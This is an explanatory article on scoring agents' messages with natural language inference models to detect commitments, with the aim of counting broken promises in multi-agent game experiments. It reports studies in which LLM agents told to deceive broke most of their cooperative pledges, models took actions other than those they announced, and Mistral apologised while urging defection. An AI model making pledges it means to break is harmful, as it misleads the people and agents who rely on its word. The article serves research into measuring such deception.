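# Using natural language inference models to score whether a message commits an agent to an action

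## What an entailment score is and what it is asked to measure

A natural language inference (NLI) classifier takes two texts and estimates how likely it is that the second follows from the first. Researchers who study whether AI agents keep their promises can give it an agent's message as the first text and a sentence such as "The agent will cooperate in the next round" as the second. They can then treat the estimate as a measure of how strongly the message commits the agent to cooperating. Few published studies use NLI this way, so most of the evidence on how well it might work comes from related NLI tasks and from studies that detected promises by other methods.

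Researchers need such a number when agents talk freely before they act. Suppose an agent in a repeated game writes "I'll cooperate next round" and then defects, meaning it takes the selfish option. Anyone can judge that case by eye, but a researcher with thousands of messages has to decide which were commitments before counting the broken ones. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of one language model play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which defecting pays more in any single round, but both players do worse if both defect. Each game ran for 30 rounds, and each player could send one sentence per round. With fifteen games for each of six pairings of personas, there were up to 5,400 messages. The researchers sorted them with regular expressions, which are character patterns that a program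 searches for, and then compared messages with moves. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their cooperative signals, neutral agents broke 1.1%, and benevolent agents broke none.

That gap is too wide for ordinary sorting errors to explain. The 84% figure, however, depends on what the patterns counted as a pledge. In one of the games, a neutral agent announced that it was defecting and added, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward." The sentence contains the word "cooperate" and refers to the future, but the agent expressed a hope without promising anything. A pattern loose enough to match it overcounts pledges, while a strict one may miss real pledges in unusual wording.

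Some experiments are designed so that each announcement simply names an action and nobody has to interpret it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on every combination of announced actions in six one-shot games and found that the models then took a different action in about 56.6% of scenarios. Entailment scores are a candidate tool for experiments in which the agents choose their own words.

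### The task and its labels

Every NLI example pairs a premise, the text taken as given, with a hypothesis, the sentence tested against it. The classifier labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if neither holds. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the labels with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which might be true of the same photo. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

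Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) turned this task into a general scoring tool in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*. They observed that a person who sorts texts by topic in effect asks whether a sentence such as "this text is about sports" is true, given the text. So they used the text as the premise, wrote each candidate category as a hypothesis, and used an entailment model to judge whether the hypothesis followed, even for categories on which the model had no labelled examples. Their categories were topics, emotions and emergency needs such as shelter or water. Scoring a promise uses the same method with a different hypothesis. But a topic or an emotion is something a text is about or expresses, whereas a promise is something its writer does by sending it, so good results on topics are weak evidence that the method works for promises.

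### From a pair of texts to a number

Researchers commonly adapt BART and DeBERTa, among other models, for NLI. Both are transformers, neural networks in which the representation of each word depends on the other words in the input. The software joins the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence with a marker between them, so the model can relate "cooperate" in the hypothesis to "work with you" in the premise at every layer. Earlier systems often worked differently. Two of the baseline models tested in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) condensed each sentence into its own list of numbers and compared the two lists only afterwards.

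At the end, a final layer maps the model's representation of the whole pair to three raw scores, one per label. Raw scores can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. With z_E, z_N and z_C as the raw scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction, the entailment score is:

P(entailment) = exp(z_E) / [exp(z_E) + exp(z_N) + exp(z_C)]

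If the raw scores are 3, 1 and −1, the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 0.4, and the three probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The entailment score for that message is 0.87.

The scores for the three labels sum to 1, so a low entailment score can mean either that the message says the agent will not cooperate (contradiction) or that it has nothing to do with cooperating (neutral). The entailment score alone does not distinguish these cases. Softmax also does not ensure that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 87% of the messages scored 0.87 are in fact commitments. Calibration has to be checked separately.

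### What "entailment" means to the classifier

A classifier learns what entailment is only from its training examples, so the instructions given to the people who wrote those examples determine what its score means. Two collections dominate the field, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) and the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI). Bowman and colleagues built SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs, by showing crowdworkers a photo caption without the photo and asking for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. Williams and colleagues used much the same procedure for MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs and premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, letters, fiction and government reports.

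Workers in both projects were to use the premise "and what you know about the world", so the entailment label doesn't require strict logical consequence. In the official example, the caption about the dogs is labeled as entailing that there are animals outdoors. The caption doesn't logically guarantee this, because the dogs could be running through a field inside a covered stadium, but a normal reader would infer it. This looseness is mostly welcome for scoring promises, since people who receive a message also read it with ordinary background knowledge.

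It makes annotators agree less. For about a tenth of SNLI, Bowman and colleagues asked four more people to label each pair, and the final label was the one that at least three of the five annotators chose. An individual annotator matched the final label 89% of the time, but all five agreed on only 58% of pairs. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The figures for MultiNLI are nearly identical. One MultiNLI pair has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." Most annotators chose neutral and one chose entailment. In many messages about future conduct, the reader can likewise tell what the writer probably means, although the writer has not quite said it.

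MultiNLI also contains more talk about the future than SNLI, whose captions describe what is visible. Williams and colleagues found modal verbs, such as "will", "might" and "should", in 28% of MultiNLI pairs but fewer than 1% of SNLI pairs. Training a classifier on SNLI alone would give it almost no examples of sentences about what somebody is going to do. MultiNLI is a better basis, though none of its genres consists of messages between players in a game or between software agents.

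MultiNLI also includes premises that make no claim, which bears directly on how models handle promises. Gubelmann, Kalouli and colleagues (2023), in *When Truth Matters*, inspected 1,000 randomly chosen premises and found that 153 made no claim because they were questions, commands or unintelligible fragments. Crowdworkers still had to write an "entailed" sentence for each. For the premise "Happy Hanukkah, everybody!", the entailed hypothesis is "Everyone, have a happy Hanukkah!" The researchers then tested three classifiers on 1,218 pairs whose premises made no claim, so the correct label was neutral. Accuracy was about 32%, no better than guessing among three labels. The models had evidently learned to compare the content of two sentences with little regard to what the writer of the premise was using it to do.

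Gubelmann and colleagues defend a strict view on which only assertions can entail anything. Their examples are questions and commands, but the criterion would seem to exclude promises too, because someone who says "I promise to cooperate" is not reporting a fact about the future. Promises can therefore be scored for entailment only because the classifiers apply a looser criterion, which also makes it unclear what exactly a high score indicates.

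### Two meanings of "commitment"

"Commitment" can mean commitment to the truth of a claim or commitment to act. Gubelmann and colleagues explain entailment in terms of the first: whoever claims that a certain company harmed national security is also committed to the claim that somebody or something did. This speaker commitment to truth is the degree to which a speaker presents a proposition as true. A weather forecaster who says "It will rain tomorrow" is strongly committed to the truth of that statement but has no duty to make it rain. A speaker commits to act by promising, agreeing or pledging to do something.

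The difference between committing to the truth of a statement and committing to an action is clearest when the statement turns out to be false. A forecaster who predicts rain on a day that stays dry has made a mistake. If an agent says "I'll cooperate" and then defects, its partner has a different kind of complaint, because the agent could have made its words true and had given the partner reason to rely on them. Research on broken promises studies this commitment to act, whereas NLI training data concern commitment to truth.

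Philosophers of language describe the difference as one between content and force. John Searle's *What is a Speech Act?* (1965) compares "Will John leave the room?", "John will leave the room" and "John, leave the room!" All three share the content that John will leave the room, but a speaker would normally use the first to ask a question, the second to make a prediction and the third to give an order. A single sentence can also have different forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or a threat, and the words alone don't determine which.

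### The parts of a promise

Research on software agents has long treated a commitment as a structured object. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adopts a six-part version from that literature, in which a debtor owes a creditor an action once a condition holds, within a time window, unless a release ends the debt. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the window and the release. It also supplies an example, in which an office assistant tells a colleague, here called Alice, "Once the agenda is final, I'll book Maple for Friday." Maple is a meeting room. The table compares the six parts with what one entailment score covers when the hypothesis is "The assistant will book Maple."

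| Part | In the example | Covered by the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | The assistant | Yes, the hypothesis names it |
| Creditor | Alice | No |
| Action | Booking the room | Yes, the hypothesis names it |
| Condition | The agenda is final | Only if the hypothesis includes it |
| Time window | Before Friday, left unsaid | Only if the hypothesis includes it |
| Release | Alice, or someone she names, calls it off | No |

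A more careful hypothesis can include the condition and the window. No score on a single message can capture release, because release happens later and in someone else's words. It also depends on who speaks. Under the rule that Wei and colleagues adopt, Alice can cancel the booking, and so can a colleague she has named to decide or a person whom the operator's policy authorises. By default, her manager cannot. If the assistant leaves the room unbooked after Alice cancels, it has not broken its commitment, although its original message would score as high as before.

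The six parts describe a commitment that already exists. What brings one into being is the subject of Searle's analysis of promising in his 1969 book *Speech Acts*. As *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* (2019) lists them, a speaker sincerely promises something to a hearer if and only if nine conditions hold:

1. Speaker and hearer can communicate normally.
2. The speaker expresses a proposition.
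3. That proposition ascribes a future act to the speaker.
4. The hearer would prefer the act to its omission, and the speaker believes this.
5. It is not obvious to both of them that the speaker would do the act anyway.
6. The speaker intends to do it.
7. The speaker intends the utterance to create an obligation to do it.
8. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise the intentions in 6 and 7, by way of what such sentences conventionally do.
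9. By the rules of the language, people use the sentence correctly and sincerely exactly when conditions 1 to 8 hold.

An entailment score with the hypothesis "The agent will do X" bears on Searle's conditions 2 and 3 for a promise, because it tests whether the message states, or lets a reader infer, a future act by the right agent. It does not test condition 7, which Searle regarded as the essential one. In later work, he described the point of a promise as "an undertaking of an obligation by the speaker to do something".

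Condition 6 seems to be a problem for research on deception, because if a promise required a real intention, an agent that never meant to cooperate would never have promised, and its defections would not break one. Searle answered that insincere promises are still promises, since the speaker need only intend the utterance to make him responsible for intending to do the act. The 2019 article rejects this, arguing that the weaker condition no longer separates sincere promises from insincere ones and that there is no promise without the intention. Searle's position is much better suited to counting broken promises, because the hearer relies on the words whether or not the speaker is sincere, and the words are what the researcher has.

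The experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggests that a message's wording reveals little about intention. Among the deceptive agent's 1,261 pledges to cooperate, the researchers tried to separate planned betrayals from cases in which the agent had meant to cooperate but a random error reversed its move. A classifier using the text of the message scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation, while one using the model's internal activations scored 1.00. The 0.65 is a rough figure, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.77, because only 25 pledges were sincere. Still, it would be unwise to read a high entailment score as a sign of good faith.

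### The assumption behind the score

Using entailment scores to find promises assumes that a statement about a message's content, "this message entails that the agent will do X", is a good stand-in for a statement about an obligation, "this message commits the agent to X".

The assumption is reasonable in some settings. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns more when the other cooperates, so the hearer's preference in condition 4 follows from the payoffs. Condition 5 also holds, because defecting earns more and so no one can take cooperation for granted. If one player tells the other "I will cooperate", the hearer has good reason to take this as a promise. The gap is also smaller under rival theories of promising. *Decision Taking versus Promise Issuing* (Bergstra, 2013) treats a promise as the expression of an intention that creates expectations in others, which puts less weight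 on obligation than Searle does.

How binding a sentence is depends partly on the people or agents who use it. The 2019 article reports fieldwork by the linguist Inge Egner in West Africa, where a guest may say "I will come to the ceremony" out of politeness, and both sides understand that it isn't binding. Language models seem to differ in a similar way. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some models treated announcements in repeated games as binding commitments, while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and oblige no one. A given sentence gets the same entailment score whichever kind of model sends it.

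The clearest example of a message that implies an action without committing the agent to it is a prediction about oneself. Suppose an agent in the repeated game, after a run of retaliation, writes to its partner, "Going by my record, I'll be back to cooperating next round." A reader would infer that the agent will cooperate, so an accurate classifier should give that hypothesis a high score. But the agent has only predicted its behaviour from its past moves, as an outside observer might, and has given its partner no assurance. If it defects, its prediction was wrong, but it broke no promise. A researcher who relies on the score would count one broken promise too many. Raising the cut-off would not reliably help, because the high score is correct for the hypothesis being tested.

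## Writing the hypothesis and computing the score

The hypothesis "The agent will cooperate" can correctly receive a high score even when the agent has promised nothing, so the wording of the hypothesis largely determines what a study measures. The score also depends on other choices. To score a set of messages, a researcher picks an NLI model, decides how much text to use as the premise, writes one hypothesis for each possible action, and runs each message-hypothesis pair through the model. If the researcher splits long messages into sentences, they also have to combine the sentence scores.

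The method comes from Yin and colleagues, who made hypotheses by filling a blank, so that "The people there need ..." became "The people there need shelter". They trained copies of BERT, an early transformer, on three entailment datasets, changing any neutral labels to "non-entailment". The model then made a separate yes-or-no decision on each hypothesis. In the emotion and emergency tasks, a text that entailed no hypothesis went into a category called "none". Such a category is useful for detecting promises, because many messages between agents commit nobody to anything. The best-known software for the method treats neutral differently, which can make an irrelevant message look like a commitment.

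### Choosing the model

Studies published in 2026 still use NLI models that were standard some years ago. Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026), in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, tested one RoBERTa model, one BART model and two DeBERTa models on comments and reviews about software. They carried out the study around May 2024, so their choice of models better reflects what was usual then. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, had three language model agents answer medical questions and checked whether agents that chose the same answer had also reasoned alike. They split each explanation into steps and used a DeBERTa-v3 model to find steps that contradicted each other.

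Wang and Yang applied a known NLI model to agents' messages, but they used it to detect contradictions between explanations rather than to detect promises. On 50 pairs of explanations, their combined measure had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the ratings of three annotators. They attribute this low correlation to the narrow range of scores in the sample. It is also little evidence of how well the NLI model performs alone, because the measure combines NLI with a second technique.

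A model's training data can matter more than its family. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer on different mixtures of data. They then altered one sentence in an English Wikipedia article and had the model find it by comparing the article with versions in ten other languages. Trained on MultiNLI alone, the model ranked the altered sentence first in 35% of cases. Adding two more general NLI datasets raised this to 39%, and adding two fact-checking datasets, which resemble the task more closely because they draw on Wikipedia, raised it to 68%. None of the five datasets consists of agents' promises, so a model's rank on standard NLI tests is a poor guide to how well it will find such promises.

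Two copies of the same model can behave differently. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, trained BERT on MultiNLI five times with different settings and random starting points. Accuracy on MultiNLI itself ranged only from 90.0% to 90.8%, but accuracy at sorting Yahoo questions by topic ranged from 26.9% to 50.2%. A study should therefore name the exact released version it used, not just "a BERT model trained on MultiNLI", and ideally the researcher should try two or three versions on a small set of hand-labelled messages before choosing.

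### Choosing the premise

The premise can be a single sentence, the whole message, or the message together with earlier conversation. For short game messages, the whole message is usually the best choice. Schuster and colleagues found that most MultiNLI premises have between 9 and 50 tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes. A message of thirty words falls within that range. Their model also worked well with much longer premises when the hypothesis was short, and its performance fell sharply only near its input limit of about 512 tokens. Long hypotheses reduced performance more, probably because they contain several claims at once. This supports putting one action in each hypothesis, although the evidence comes from news and similar documents.

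Splitting a short message into sentences can remove information needed to score it. Suppose an agent writes, "Option B worked well for us. I'll choose it again." The second sentence contains the pledge, but only the first names the option. The model can connect "it" to Option B if the premise is the whole message.

Long messages may be better scored one sentence at a time. Schuster and colleagues tested this on documents of more than 512 tokens, with hypotheses of at most 20. When they gave the model each document in one piece, with the end cut off, it had an F1 of 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. Scoring each sentence separately and taking the strongest result raised F1 to 0.41.

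Including earlier conversation in the premise helps with replies such as "Agreed", which mean nothing alone. But it also adds the partner's promises, which the model may attribute to the wrong agent.

The message and the hypothesis may also differ in grammatical person. Agents write "I", while a researcher would naturally write "The agent will choose Option B". The researcher can fix this by writing the hypothesis as "I will choose Option B". Prefixing the message with "The agent says:" seems worse, because the resulting premise, read strictly, means only that the agent said something.

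### Writing one hypothesis per action

In a two-option game, the researcher needs at least two hypotheses, one for each option. Each should specify the round if the agents may be talking about different rounds. Choosing the verb is harder, and the table lists four candidates for a game in which Option B is the cooperative move.

| Hypothesis | What a high score should indicate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
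| I will cooperate next round | The message implies that the agent will do what it calls cooperating | The agent may use the word for the wrong option |
| I will choose Option B next round | The message implies a specific move | A mere prediction implies it too |
| I promise to choose Option B next round | The agent gives its word | Plain pledges such as "I'll choose Option B" may score low |
| I intend to choose Option B next round | The agent has a plan | An agent can report a plan and leave itself free to change it |

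No published study seems to have compared these wordings on agents' messages, so choosing among them depends on evidence from related tasks and on reasoning. The "promise" version seems closest to a commitment to act. But classifiers trained on standard NLI data are not very sensitive to what a writer is using a sentence to do, as Gubelmann and colleagues found with questions and commands. Adding "promise" to the hypothesis may do little more than raise the scores of messages that contain the word. "I will choose Option B" is the safer main hypothesis, because a researcher can compare it directly with the recorded move. The "promise" version is useful as a second score, and messages on which the two scores disagree are worth reading by hand.

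Yin and colleagues compared hypotheses worded with category names and with dictionary definitions. For example, one hypothesis said a text was about sports, and another said it was about "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". On topics, their MultiNLI model reached 43.4% accuracy with the names and 17.2% with the definitions. This result suggests that the added precision of a philosopher's definition, such as "The agent undertakes an obligation to choose Option B", would hurt more than it helped.

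They also found that the emergency categories "water", "shelter" and "food" worked much better than "evacuation", "infrastructure" and "regime change". They thought this was because the harder categories are more abstract, though the easier ones were also more frequent in the data. If abstractness was the cause, that is another reason to prefer a named option over "cooperate".

Newer evidence suggests that no wording is best for every model. Alfayez and Binkhonain tried seven sets of labels on seven datasets. The labels ranged from the bare word "Positive" to "An app review with positive sentiment" and a list of more than twenty emotion words. The larger DeBERTa model with the "with positive sentiment" wording came first in their statistical ranking of the NLI models. The smaller DeBERTa model ranked highest with the bare labels, and RoBERTa with "A positive app review". A researcher should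 therefore choose the model and the wording together. However, these results concern sentiment, which is easier to name in one word than a promise is.

One test by Ma and colleagues raises a related concern, although their main experiments did not vary the wording of the hypotheses. They shuffled the words of each input and ran the models again. The accuracy of the MultiNLI model rose by 1.6 points on Yahoo topics and 2.7 points on news topics, and fell by 6.4 points on film reviews. Word order evidently contributed little on these tasks, but it often determines what a promise means. "If you choose A, I will choose B" and "If you choose B, I will choose A" contain the same words and describe opposite policies. The models in that test were small by current standards, and newer ones may do better. A researcher can check this quickly by scoring twenty or thirty such pairs.

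Spelling can also matter. In the Hugging Face forum thread *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, one user reported that changing "Hey" to "hey" changed the predicted category. If the game's prompt spells "OptionB" as one word, agents may do the same, and the hypothesis should then match. It is also sensible to write several versions of each hypothesis and report how much the results vary between them. If changing "will choose" to "is going to choose" doubles the count of broken promises, the count depends too much on wording to be published.

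### Turning raw scores into one number

For each pair, the model produces three raw scores, which a researcher can convert into a single number in at least three ways. The results can differ greatly. Suppose an agent writes "Good luck next round!" and the hypothesis "I will choose Option B next round" receives raw scores of −2 for contradiction, 3 for neutral and 0 for entailment. Neutral is correctly the highest by a wide margin.

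Softmax over all three labels gives

exp(0) / [exp(0) + exp(3) + exp(−2)] = 1 / (1 + 20.09 + 0.14) ≈ 0.05.

Dropping neutral and comparing entailment only with contradiction gives

exp(0) / [exp(0) + exp(−2)] = 1 / (1 + 0.14) ≈ 0.88.

The same model output now looks like strong evidence of a commitment. Both calculations are valid, but the first gives the probability that the message entails the hypothesis, while the second gives that probability on the assumption that the message either entails or contradicts the hypothesis. That assumption is false for a message that merely wishes someone luck.

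The remaining method scores the hypotheses relative to each other. The researcher takes only the raw entailment score for each hypothesis and applies softmax across them. If "I will choose Option B" has a raw entailment score of 0 and "I will choose Option A" has −1.5, the results are about 0.82 and 0.18. Raw scores of −6 and −7.5 would give the same results, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. The final scores always sum to 1, even if the message commits the agent to nothing.

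| Method | Formula for hypothesis k | A message that commits to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels | exp(E_k) / [exp(E_k) + exp(N_k) + exp(C_k)] | Scores low if the model recognises it as neutral |
| Neutral dropped | exp(E_k) / [exp(E_k) + exp(C_k)] | Can score anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Competing hypotheses | exp(E_k) / [exp(E_1) + exp(E_2) + ...] | Some option must score at least 1 divided by the number of options |

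In the formulas, E, N and C are the raw scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

Many researchers will use one of the last two methods without choosing it, because both are built into the zero-shot classification pipeline from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains software for running them. The pipeline's developer explained the calculations in *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*. By default, the candidate labels compete with one another. If the user turns on a setting called multi_label (originally multi_class), the pipeline scores each label separately, comparing entailment with contradiction and ignoring neutral. The code of Informers, a Ruby version of the pipeline, also ignores neutral whenever the user supplies only one label, because a single label in a competition would always score 1. A researcher who tests only "I will choose Option B" therefore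 gets the calculation that produced 0.88 above.

MindNLP's *zero shot classification* page, which covers another version of the pipeline, gives an example of labels competing. For the message "I have a problem with my iphone that needs to be resolved asap!!", the label "urgent" scores 0.504 and "phone" scores 0.479. Both clearly apply, but each gets only about half because the labels share a fixed total. Similarly, if a message commits an agent to two compatible actions, such as sharing a file and joining a call, each promise could lower the other's score and make it look doubtful.

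Scoring labels separately solves that problem but can give many labels high scores. In *New pipeline for zero-shot text classification*, a user who scored a list of custom tags this way reported many scores above 0.9. One would expect this if neutral texts often lean slightly towards entailment, but the post doesn't establish the cause.

Schuster and colleagues compared the three-label score with the neutral-dropped score on a large set of documents labelled only "entailed" or "not entailed". They called a pair entailed if its score was above 0.5. With three labels, they found 80% of the entailed pairs, and 22% of the pairs they flagged were correct. Dropping neutral raised the first figure to 95% and lowered the second to 19%. The difference in false alarms is modest, but the dataset's non-entailed pairs were made by altering texts that had been entailed, so few were off the subject. Ordinary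 chat between agents contains far more irrelevant text, so dropping neutral would probably add more false alarms there.

The three-label score is the best starting point for detecting commitments because it counts a message's irrelevance to the action as evidence against a commitment. The Hugging Face pipeline has no setting for this score, so the researcher has to run the model directly. Example code in SHAP's *Multi-Input Text Explanation* runs a BART model this way and applies a softmax to all three raw scores. That model outputs scores for contradiction, neutral and entailment, in that order. Other models use other orders, and a program that assumes the wrong one will report contradiction as entailment without an error message. Saving all three raw scores for every pair is worthwhile because anyone can then recompute the results by another method.

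The pipeline's default template inserts each label into "This example is ...", so a researcher who enters the label "cooperate" is testing whether the message entails "This example is cooperate." The user has to replace the template, for instance with one that contains only the label placeholder, and enter full sentences as labels.

Researchers should also print the formula they used and check it. In *LIME*, Park and Lee (2022) used a BART model trained on MultiNLI to sort texts and kept only the labels with a confidence of at least 50%. They define confidence as a softmax across the entailment probabilities of all the hypotheses. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so with four categories the highest value this formula can give is e / (e + 3), or about 0.48, and with more categories the maximum is lower. One of their datasets had four categories and another had fourteen, so anyone who followed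 the printed definition would discard every label in both. Presumably Park and Lee applied the softmax to raw scores instead.

### Combining sentence scores

Splitting a message into sentences produces several scores for each hypothesis. The two simplest ways to combine them are taking the maximum or the mean, and both depend on the length of the message.

Averaging the sentence scores gives a promise less weight in a longer message. Suppose one sentence scores 0.95 and every other sentence scores 0.02. The mean is about 0.49 in a message of two sentences and about 0.11 in a message of ten, although the agent has made the same promise in both and its partner would hold it to that promise either way. An agent that surrounds its promises with small talk would therefore appear to make fewer of them.

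Taking the maximum keeps the promise's score at 0.95 but gives long messages more chances of a false alarm. If the NLI model wrongly gives a high score to 2% of sentences that contain no commitment, and these errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 2% for a one-sentence message and 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, for a twenty-sentence message. This could distort a comparison between the models writing the messages. A model that writes longer messages will seem to make more promises, and it will also seem to break more, because it may not do things it never promised.

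The maximum is still the better choice for promises, because a single sentence can make a promise. Schuster and colleagues took the maximum for each label, so they also kept the strongest contradiction, and the higher of the two scores decided the result. This helps when an agent writes "I'll choose Option B" and takes it back two sentences later. They then joined the sentences that most strongly supported the hypothesis with those that most strongly contradicted it and ran the model again on the combined text. On contracts averaging about 80 sentences, this raised the average F1 from 0.415 to 0.528 for a model that had seen no contracts in training. It did not improve results on their other set of long documents.

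Contracts are closer to promises than news articles are, since they consist largely of obligations. But lawyers write those obligations out in full, which agents in a chat rarely do. For chat, sentence scores may be most useful for showing a human reader where to look. In the contracts, the model's top-ranked sentence was one that annotators had marked as evidence in 61% of cases, compared with less than 1% for a randomly chosen sentence.

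Wang and Yang combined the two rules by matching each step in one agent's explanation to the most similar step in the other's, then averaging over all the steps. Averaging suited their purpose because they wanted to know whether two whole explanations agreed. Someone looking for a single promise in a long message doesn't need the rest of the message to agree with it.

### When agents call defection cooperation

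A recent experiment shows how much can depend on whether the hypothesis names an option or uses the word "cooperate". *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied apologies in the prisoner's dilemma. The players were Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each playing against a copy of itself. Option A was defection and Option B was cooperation, and the players received penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the standard version, each player received 2 if both chose B and 6 if both chose A. If they chose differently, the one who chose A received 0 and the other 10. Two further versions changed the penalties for matching choices but kept the dilemma.

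The researchers made up the outcome of the first round instead of having the agents play it, and told both agents, for example, that one had cooperated and the other had defected. Each agent then decided whether to apologise and, if so, wrote a message of up to 30 words and gave a reason. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its opponent's penalty points and explain the decision. Each agent saw what the other had written and offered, then chose A or B for the next round in a separate prompt. The researchers ran every condition ten times and collected 8,640 two-agent records across both experiments.

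The strangest results came from 30 trials in the second experiment, where Mistral apologised every time even though it had supposedly cooperated and its opponent had defected. Its apologies mentioned rebuilding trust, but it transferred no points, and its explanations encouraged both players to choose Option A next. It then chose Option A in all 30 trials, while its opponent chose Option B in 21. Ufeoshi and colleagues sorted the explanations by theme with a BART classifier, which labelled all 30 as encouraging mutual Option A. When Mistral had been the one to defect, the classifier labelled 60% of its explanations as encouraging mutual Option B.

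This may be a published use of NLI to score what agents say they will do, since the Hugging Face pipeline uses a BART model trained on MultiNLI by default. But BART can be trained for many tasks, and Ufeoshi and colleagues do not say which version they used or whether it had NLI training. They describe the categories as the "dominant message themes", which would fit a method in which the categories compete. In that case, 30 out of 30 would mean that mutual Option A scored higher than the other categories each time, even if the explanations did not strongly entail it. The 30 labels may also amount to far fewer independent tests, because Mistral repeated itself. In two of the trials that the article prints, its apologies are identical word for word, although it had cooperated in one and defected in the other.

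The messages are more informative than the classifier's totals. In the table, "cooperated" means the agent chose Option B, which is the cooperative choice under the payoffs.

| Agent | Words from its message | Next move | Cooperated? | Chose the option it named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, trial 2884 | "Let's both cooperate with OptionA going forward" | Option A | No | Yes |
| Claude, trial 612 (second player) | "Let's coordinate on mutual OptionA" and "I'll cooperate next round" | Option B | Yes | No |
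| Gemini, trial 102 | "I promise to cooperate next round" | Option B | Yes | Yes |

Gemini's message causes no difficulty. Gemini also wrote that it was "fully committed to choosing OptionB", and it chose Option B even though its opponent defected. Claude's two messages are proposals, which raise a separate problem, but the second also contains a plain pledge. With the hypothesis "I will cooperate next round", a researcher who took cooperation to mean Option B would conclude that Claude kept its promise in trial 612. With "I will choose Option A next round", the same message and move would look like a broken promise. In trial 2884, Claude would appear to break its promise under the first hypothesis and keep it under the second.

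Ufeoshi and colleagues could not tell whether such messages came from an attempt to persuade, a misreading of the payoffs, or a mismatch between writing a message and choosing a move. They chose the examples to illustrate what can happen, so the examples don't show how common the confusion is. An NLI model's only input is the message and the hypothesis. Unless the researcher includes the payoffs in the premise, nothing in that input identifies Option A as defection, and the model may well be right to classify "cooperate with OptionA" as an offer to cooperate.

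The researcher can avoid part of the problem by scoring the options by name, then using the payoff table to identify which one counts as cooperation. The "cooperate" hypothesis is still worth running separately. If a message scores high for both "I will cooperate" and "I will choose Option A", the agent has probably misdescribed the game, and someone should read the message before counting the next move as a kept or broken promise.

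## Calibrating the score and choosing a threshold

To count commitments, a researcher has to pick a threshold and count every message that scores at or above it. A threshold of 0.8 has a clear meaning if about 80% of the messages that score 0.8 are commitments. Training an NLI classifier doesn't guarantee this, because crowdworkers labelled its training pairs for entailment, not commitment.

Counting with a single threshold rests on five assumptions:

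1. Commitments generally score higher than other messages.
2. Scores match frequencies, so that 0.8 means 80%.
3. Both of these hold for agents' messages as well as for the texts in the training data.
4. Commitments are about as common in the new messages as in the messages used to choose the threshold.
5. One threshold suits every action, every speaker and every wording of the hypothesis.

Every study needs scores that rank pledges above small talk. If both get the same scores, no threshold or later correction can separate them. It matters less if the scores don't match how often messages are actually commitments, because a researcher with labelled messages can still find a good threshold by trial. Calibration becomes necessary when the researcher wants to derive the threshold from how serious each kind of error is, or to adjust it for a new set of messages.

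### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts labelled messages into bins by score, compares the mean score in each bin with the share of messages there that really are commitments, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |share of commitments in bin k − mean score in bin k|

Here n_k is the number of messages in bin k and n is the total. The table shows the calculation for an invented set of 200 messages.

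| Range of scores | Messages | Mean score | Commitments | Share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 120 | 0.03 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 50 | 0.60 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Above 0.67 | 30 | 0.95 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.25, or about 0.10, but the scores are worst calibrated where a threshold is likely to fall. Most messages in an ordinary chat promise nothing and score near zero, so the ECE can be low even when the high scores are badly off. It is worth printing the whole table because the average doesn't show where the errors are.

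Published ECE figures for NLI usually measure how closely the probability of the highest-scoring label matches how often that label is right. A classifier can do well on this measure by recognising neutral pairs, so someone looking for commitments should compute the ECE from the entailment score itself, as in the table.

ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, so *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on large language models as judges, relies mainly on log loss and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the truth, counting a commitment as 1 and anything else as 0. Suppose 10% of messages are commitments and a useless classifier gives every message a score of 0.10. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.09, which also looks low, so a useful classifier needs a Brier score well below 0.09 on the same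 messages.

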